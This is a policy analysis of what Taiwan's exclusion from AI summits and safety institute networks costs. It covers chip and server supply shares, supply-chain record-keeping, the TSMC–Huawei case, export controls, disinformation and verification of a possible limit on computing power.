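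Diplomats from the two sides quote APEC's memorandum in support of opposing positions, so a summit host would want to read its terms on names, ranks and invitations before deciding which to copy.

Inviting Taiwan would provide better evidence of how China would respond than any archive. If Switzerland offered Taiwanese officials a place in Geneva in June 2027 as guests under the name "Chinese Taipei", China would have to choose whether to attend, send someone junior or stay away. Taipei might refuse the name, and one summit would not show how Beijing behaves everywhere, but China's response would be the first direct evidence from an AI summit.

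## What is lost when a leading chip producer has no seat

Hou, the deputy digital minister, says Taiwan makes over 90% of the world's advanced chips and AI servers. That is about right for AI accelerators, but for servers it can only be right if it includes those that Taiwanese companies assemble in Mexico, the United States and elsewhere. Where the servers are assembled matters for what Taipei could contribute to AI safety, because a government can inspect a factory on its own territory far more easily than one its companies own abroad.

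### Taiwan's share of chips, packaging and servers

Taiwan's share of advanced chip fabrication depends on which manufacturing processes count as advanced. Evertiq reported figures from the market researcher TrendForce showing that in 2023 Taiwan had 68% of world capacity for 16/14-nanometre and newer processes, and nearly 80% for 7-nanometre and newer ones (smaller numbers mean newer processes). In Observador, the foreign minister put Taiwan's share at 90% of "the most advanced" chips and over 60% of all chips.

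Accelerators use some of the newest processes. *Taiwan critical to AI hardware resilience* (Yeh, 2026) cites Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, which found that TSMC makes nearly all advanced AI chips, including Nvidia's Blackwell processors. TSMC has plants abroad, but SemiAnalysis' *TSMC overseas fabs a success* puts over 90% of the company's total capacity in Taiwan. Together, these figures make Hou's 90% plausible for accelerators, though neither measures it directly.

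Taiwan's share of advanced chip production will probably fall. TrendForce expects Taiwan to have about 55% by 2030 and the United States about 28%, according to SemiMedia's *Global chip capacity shifts as U.S. advanced node share seen reaching 28%* (2025). The Taiwanese economist Lien Hsien-ming expects production of the newest chips to move more slowly, estimating in IntelliNews' *Limited shift of TSMC's advanced chips to US expected* (2026) that less than 15% of TSMC's most advanced production would be in the United States by 2029. Both forecasts could be right, since Intel and Samsung are also expanding there.

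After fabrication, advanced packaging joins each processor to stacks of fast memory. TSMC's method, CoWoS, is one of the main bottlenecks in making AI chips, according to *El "epicentro" de la IA* (Castro Bugarín, 2026). DIGITIMES forecast world capacity for this kind of packaging at 1.3 million wafers in 2026, with 28% of it "CoWoS-like", which seems to mean similar methods at other companies. If so, TSMC would have about 72%. ASE, another Taiwanese company, also packages AI chips.

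Even some American-made chips go to Taiwan for packaging. TrendForce (2025) reported that in December 2025 TSMC still had to ship wafers from its American plant to Taiwan for assembly and testing. TSMC plans to open its first advanced packaging plant in Arizona by 2029.

Servers are much more spread out. Foxconn alone has about 40% of the world market for AI servers, according to Castro Bugarín, and Quanta and Wistron are also large producers. All three are Taiwanese, but Mexico exported US$46.9 billion of servers to the United States in the first five months of 2026, just behind Taiwan, according to Channel Insider's *Taiwanese Server Makers Turn Mexico Into a Major US AI Hub* (2026). If Mexico sells almost as much as Taiwan, then Taiwan can supply little more than half of American server imports. (These figures cover business servers in general, and a server from Mexico may contain boards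 from Taiwan.)

The 90% figure for servers is also at least two years old. Chuang and Tai already described that share as under threat in October 2024, in *Taiwan's 90% AI server market share at risk as manufacturers expand globally*. But Edward Lin, of the Taiwanese research institute MIC, told the Taipei Times in September 2026 that Taiwan would remain these manufacturers' main base for AI servers.

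### A batch of 100,000 accelerators

Suppose an American developer orders 100,000 Nvidia accelerators to train a model in Texas. Morgan Stanley forecast that Nvidia would ship 5.4 million chips in 2026 and use about 595,000 packaging wafers (SemiMedia, 2025), or roughly nine chips per wafer. At that rate, the order would need about 11,000 wafers, less than 1% of the world capacity forecast by DIGITIMES. An outsider could not detect an order this small from published production totals, so verifying it would require company records.

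| Step | Where it happens | Who holds which records | Which government can compel disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Mainly California | Nvidia: the design, the order and the intended customer | United States |
| Fabrication | Mainly Taiwan, some in Arizona | TSMC: the customer, the circuit layout and the number of wafers | Taiwan; the United States in Arizona and through export law |
| Packaging and testing | Mainly Taiwan | TSMC, ASE or the American firm Amkor: the number of working chips | Taiwan; the United States through export law |
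| Server assembly | Taiwan, Southeast Asia, Mexico, the United States | Foxconn, Quanta or Wistron: which chips went into which server, and who bought it | The government where the plant is; Taiwan over the parent company |
| Delivery | Each border on the route | Shippers, resellers and customs offices | Each government on the route |
| Use | Texas | The data centre's operator: who uses the chips and for what | United States |

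The number of working accelerators is known only at packaging and testing. Their fast memory comes mostly from South Korea, so memory suppliers' sales records are a rough check on the packagers' count.

Assembly then splits the batch among several countries. According to MIC's Lin, plants in Vietnam mainly build the trays that hold the processors, plants in Mexico assemble complete servers, and plants in the United States install them in racks near the customer. By this point, there may be no Taiwanese official near the hardware, though a company in Taipei probably still has the paperwork.

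The United States can obtain information at nearly every step because its foreign direct product rule applies American export law to goods made abroad with American technology. A covered chip stays under that law even after a foreign company builds it into a server, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). American officials cannot search an office in Taiwan, but if a company withholds records, they can refuse a licence or threaten a penalty.

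### Which safety measures would need Taiwan

Taiwan would be most useful for counting chips. An inspector could compare the wafers TSMC processed, the working accelerators that came out of packaging, and the accelerators Nvidia sold. The totals should match after allowing for defects, and a gap could mean that someone had diverted chips.

But the US government could get most of the count without Taiwan's help. Nvidia's chips provide 60% of the computing power that Stanford's AI Index counted, and Google's and Amazon's provide the next-largest shares. All three companies are American. Taiwanese records would be more useful for checking what the designers reported and for counting chips that TSMC makes for customers outside the United States. Neither government could count chips that Chinese factories make for Huawei.

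Tracing resold servers depends on Taiwan when they pass through it. A reseller can buy servers legally, declare a false destination and send them to China. Taiwanese customs officers can stop the shipment, and prosecutors can question the people involved. Taiwan's government can offer little except the assembler's sales records once a server has left a plant in Mexico.

Location checks built into a chip would need much less from Taiwan's government. In one design, a computer at a known place sends the accelerator a message, and the correct reply can be produced only with a secret key stored in the chip. Signals travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre, so if the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, the signal has covered at most 2,000 kilometres there and back, and the chip must be within 1,000 kilometres of the computer. A smuggler could make the chip seem farther away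 by delaying the reply, but could not make the signal travel faster than light.

Nvidia would design such a check, Washington could require it, and TSMC would manufacture whatever circuits the design contained. Taiwan could help stop anyone from copying the secret keys at a factory, but that is ordinary factory security and does not require a seat at an international forum.

A limit on very large training runs would rely mainly on the countries that host the data centres. The computation in a run is roughly the number of chips, times the speed of each chip, times the share of that speed achieved, times the duration. For example, 100,000 accelerators that can each perform 10^15 operations a second would perform about 3 × 10^26 operations if they ran at 40% of that speed for 90 days. A chip count therefore gives the largest run a cluster could complete in that time, but the same chips could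 be used to run a chatbot instead. Only the operator's records or an inspection could show how they were used.

Taiwan could still help find an undeclared cluster. If Taiwanese factory records showed that 100,000 accelerators had gone to a country whose known data centres held only 40,000, inspectors would have a reason to look for the rest.

### The TSMC chips in Huawei's processors

In late 2024, the Canadian firm TechInsights took apart a Huawei Ascend 910B AI processor and found TSMC-made chips inside. Washington had restricted Huawei's access to advanced chips since 2020. TSMC had made the chips for another Chinese customer, the designer Sophgo, and stopped supplying it once the connection became known. Sophgo denied doing business with Huawei.

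The United States put Sophgo on its trade blacklist and investigated whether TSMC had broken export rules. Sources told Reuters that TSMC might face a fine of US$1 billion or more, according to Tweakers' Dutch article on the agency's report, *Reuters*. The case against TSMC was that it should have recognised the risk of its chips reaching a company such as Huawei, so even an innocent mistake about Sophgo might not have been a full defence.

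In January 2025, the US export-control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security, issued new checks for chip factories and packagers in *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). The rule addresses the same weakness, though its summary does not mention Huawei. A manufacturer must presume that certain advanced chips are for data centres, and so need a licence, unless it can show otherwise. It can do so through a designer or packager that Washington has approved, or a designer that meets the criteria for "authorised" status. The rule also introduced quarterly reports on authorised designers, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS implements additional due diligence measures*.

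A Taiwanese seat at an AI summit would probably not have prevented any of this. The Bletchley and Seoul summits took place before the discovery, but neither examined chipmakers' customers. The safety institutes test models and do not trace hardware. TSMC needed to know who was behind an order from Sophgo, and governments would have been unlikely to share such commercial or intelligence information at a meeting with Chinese officials present.

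A smaller group of chip-producing governments might have helped if its members had compared suspicious orders and designs, and they could have formed it without a summit. Taiwan and the United States could also have compared these between themselves, and have since taken steps toward doing so.

### Taiwan's own export controls

Taiwan responded first by restricting exports to particular buyers, such as Huawei and the Chinese chipmaker SMIC in 2025. Its list of restricted companies still differs from the US list. In August 2026, a researcher quoted in Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan should review past U.S. export control listings* recommended that Taiwan review the companies the United States had listed before 2022, without automatically copying every American decision.

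The larger gap was in Taiwan's criminal law. Someone who sent a server with restricted Nvidia chips from Taiwan to China could be breaking American law without committing an export crime in Taiwan, so prosecutors had to charge suspected smugglers under other laws. In June 2026, Bloomberg reported that Taipei was considering much stricter controls, which could draw a rebuke from Beijing (Taipei Times, *Taiwan mulls curbs on AI chip exports to China to align*, 2026).

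The economics minister, Kung Ming-hsin, confirmed to Bloomberg in October that Taiwan planned to add AI servers and cutting-edge chips to its list of controlled goods. Sending them to China without permission would become a crime under the Foreign Trade Act, he said. The Straits Times' *Taiwan to curb AI chip exports to China as part of* (2026) reports that he did not say when the change would take effect. The maximum sentence would be five years in prison, according to Tom's Hardware's *Taiwan targets illicit AI server exports to China with five-year prison terms*.

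Kung attributed the change to commitments in Taiwan's 2026 trade agreement with the United States. Under the same agreement, Taiwan's economics ministry plans to align local rules with the American foreign direct product rule, according to *Taiwan eyes US FDPR alignment to block AI transshipment* (Chuang, 2026). So the most relevant change in Taiwanese law came through trade talks, despite Taiwan's absence from the AI forums.

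The new law would also let Taiwanese prosecutors send small resellers who break it to prison, which American rules alone cannot do. Washington can threaten TSMC because TSMC depends on American technology and customers, but it has far less influence over a small reseller in Taipei with no American business.

### How much Washington can already require

The case that little is lost starts from American export law, which became stricter in November 2026. A new rule requires a licence for advanced chips bound for any data centre that gives companies from China or certain other countries access to computing power above a threshold. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts that threshold at the equivalent of about 750 Nvidia H100 chips, so a cluster of 100,000 would have more than 130 times that amount. Exporters are expected to keep records of the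 checks that data centres make on their customers.

The rule also closes much of the gap seen in the Sophgo case. TSMC must now check where a chip designer is located and where its ultimate parent is headquartered. If either is in China, TSMC must generally presume that an advanced chip needs a licence unless Washington has cleared the designer. Taiwanese designers can qualify as authorised, but those headquartered in Israel cannot, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

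TSMC appears to have reacted within days. It held back several shipments to Chinese and other designers while it checked whether they complied, according to a Nikkei Asia report cited in The Vanguard USA's *TSMC Reportedly Holds Shipments Under New BIS Chip Rule* (2026). TSMC has not confirmed this. If the report is accurate, an American agency changed what Taiwanese factories shipped faster than any AI summit could have agreed on text about chips.

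Taiwan's economics ministry responded to the US export-control rule by saying that Taiwanese companies mostly build to order and that the American customer applies to Washington for any licence, according to UDN's *美國BIS對超級智慧晶片、伺服器遠端存取出口管制升級 經濟部說話了* (2026). It promised to explain the rule to companies and keep discussing controls with American officials, and did not present the rule as a challenge to its authority. Taipei is therefore already part of the arrangement that most affects chips in practice, but mainly as a partner in carrying out American policy.

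Taiwanese companies can also speak for themselves, and a TSMC engineer could tell a summit more about counting wafers than a digital ministry official could. The summits' declarations are not binding, so sending an official delegation would not have given Taiwan a vote on chip rules.

This is a strong case that exclusion has not yet damaged control of the chip supply. It is weaker evidence about the future, because American export law follows American policy, which changes. The United States had a policy of refusing licences to export Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China, but in January 2026 a rule in the Federal Register introduced case-by-case review. The chips must be independently tested in the United States before export, even though TSMC makes them in Taiwan. The November rule removed an earlier control on exporting the weights of advanced models, the numbers that determine how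 a trained model behaves.

Enforcement varies too. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) postponed a deadline in its rule for chip factories. A member of Congress has urged the government to make chipmakers check their customers properly, according to Tom's Hardware's *US lawmaker wants gov't to enforce regulation*.

The records that the US government collects do not automatically reach anyone else. A safety institute in Tokyo or an adviser to the UN's Scientific Panel cannot look up how many accelerators TSMC made last quarter. TSMC could not simply tell them, because its customers expect confidentiality. A company representative also cannot promise what Taiwanese customs officers will do. A government delegation could offer to change the law or release combined totals, but there is no evidence that Taiwan's government would want to publish figures its largest company regards as secret.

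### Language tests, disinformation and incident reports

Economic Daily News based its call for Taiwanese tests in Traditional Chinese on the Scientific Panel's finding that AI models cover few of the world's languages. But Traditional Chinese is a poor example of a neglected language, because developers have a great deal of Chinese text and software can convert most characters between the traditional and simplified scripts.

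In Taiwan, the problem is usually the content of a model's answer, which may be in correct Traditional Chinese but use a mainland term or describe the wrong legal procedure. Such errors could be dangerous in medicine or an emergency, and Taiwan's evaluation centre is better placed to notice them than a foreign institute. The Panel's finding applies more directly to Taiwan's smaller languages, such as Hakka and its Indigenous languages, which have much less text available.

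A seat in the safety institute network would let the centre suggest such questions for joint tests and learn how other institutes write theirs. The centre can already publish its questions and work with individual partners, as it does with the French laboratory LNE, but it misses regular exchange with all the institutes, including any details they share only among themselves. The effect on safety is probably small so far, because the centre does not test for the dangerous capabilities that most concern the institutes.

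Taiwan's experience with disinformation is harder to replace. Before its presidential election in January 2024, a group that Microsoft linked to China spread an audio clip, probably made with AI, in which Foxconn founder Terry Gou seemed to endorse another candidate. Microsoft said the group was the first state-backed one it had seen use AI-generated material to try to influence a foreign election. Other governments would soon face similar clips, and Taiwanese officials had already had to decide how quickly to respond and what to tell voters.

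Some of that knowledge did reach the people who needed it. Microsoft published its findings, and Audrey Tang described Taiwan's approach to deepfakes at the institutes' meeting in San Francisco. Publications and a single talk are least likely to convey what Taiwan's security agencies know about who made the clips. The agencies would not share that in a forum that includes China. They would be more likely to give it to Washington or Tokyo in private, and Taiwan does not need a seat to do that.

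Exchanging reports of AI incidents could become more important. If an AI agent broke into the systems of a Taiwanese chip factory, other governments would want to know quickly, and Taiwan would want the same warning about an attack elsewhere. The AI summits, the safety institute network and the Global Dialogue have no published system for governments to send each other such reports, so Taiwan has not been shut out of a working exchange there. Like all other governments, Taiwan's is outside the planned channel between the United States and China.

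### What exclusion from the World Health Organization suggests

Supporters of a Taiwanese seat often point to Taiwan's long exclusion from international health governance. SARS reached the island in March 2003, but the World Health Organization did not send experts until May, weeks after American specialists had arrived. An AI emergency in Taiwan might go the same way, with the United States helping first and any international body later.

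The better-known dispute is over an email that Taiwan's disease control agency sent to the World Health Organization (WHO) on 31 December 2019. The agency asked about patients with an unusual pneumonia in Wuhan and mentioned that they were in isolation. Taipei later argued that any health professional would have taken this to mean that the disease could spread between people. The WHO replied that the agency had not said so in the email. A Taiwanese official with regular access to WHO meetings might have been able to explain the concern and press for an answer. But the WHO also learned of the outbreak from other sources that day, so the effect of the email alone is uncertain.

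Taiwan's Covid-19 record in 2020 counts partly against the claim that exclusion does great harm. Taiwan was absent from the World Health Assembly that year, yet it recorded only seven deaths from the disease. Other countries may have lost more than Taiwan did, since they could have copied its early measures. But much of the information was public. In March 2020, Jason Wang, Chun Ng and Robert Brook published a study in JAMA, a leading medical journal, that listed at least 124 actions Taiwan had taken. Governments that ignored this study might also have ignored a Taiwanese observer in Geneva.

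The comparison also has limits because the World Health Organization does far more than the AI forums. Its members have a binding duty to report serious outbreaks, and it passes on warnings that hospitals and border officials can use the same day. An AI summit lasts a few days and ends in a declaration, so missing one harms a government far less than missing a disease warning. If governments created a similar duty to report AI incidents and left Taiwan out, the experience of 2003 and 2019 would be much more relevant.

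In one respect, Taiwan is in a stronger position on AI than on health. Other countries would need years to replace the accelerators TSMC makes, so they have a practical reason to deal with Taipei whether or not it has a seat. They could manage a pandemic without Taiwanese cooperation, though perhaps less well.

### Losses so far, and under a binding limit on computing power

The losses so far are modest. Taiwan has no adviser on the International AI Safety Report and takes no part in the AI safety institutes' joint tests. Its officials cannot ask a summit to discuss a risk to the chip supply, and they learn less about what other governments are planning. None of this is known to have caused an accident or let a dangerous model go untested. The TSMC–Huawei case was a serious control failure, but there is no sign that exclusion from an AI forum contributed to it.

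Taiwan's exclusion would matter more under a binding agreement on computing power. Suppose the United States and China agreed to cap the number of accelerators in any training cluster. Each would want proof that the other was not secretly building a second cluster. TSMC's records would be among the best evidence available. Without them, inspectors would have to rely on declarations from chip designers and data-centre operators.

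Washington could offer to supply the Taiwanese figures under its export law. China would depend on its main rival for information about that rival's own chips, so it would probably want inspectors to check at the factory. But Beijing, which claims Taiwan as its territory, might insist that inspections there required its consent, and Taipei would refuse to admit anyone on those terms. Even if Taipei took part itself, Beijing might doubt figures from a government that relies on the United States for its defence.

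The International Atomic Energy Agency recognised Beijing in place of Taipei in December 1971, but its inspectors still check nuclear material in Taiwan under an agreement that also includes the United States. A similar agreement for chips could let inspectors count accelerators at TSMC's plants without making Taiwan a member of an international body.

Taiwan would then lack influence over the rules. Inspectors would need to see some production records, but they might also ask for customers' chip designs, which TSMC has strong commercial reasons to protect. A cap on accelerators could also eliminate much of TSMC's revenue. Taipei could refuse to cooperate, or bargain through Washington, but it would have no delegation at the talks where other governments decided what to ask for.
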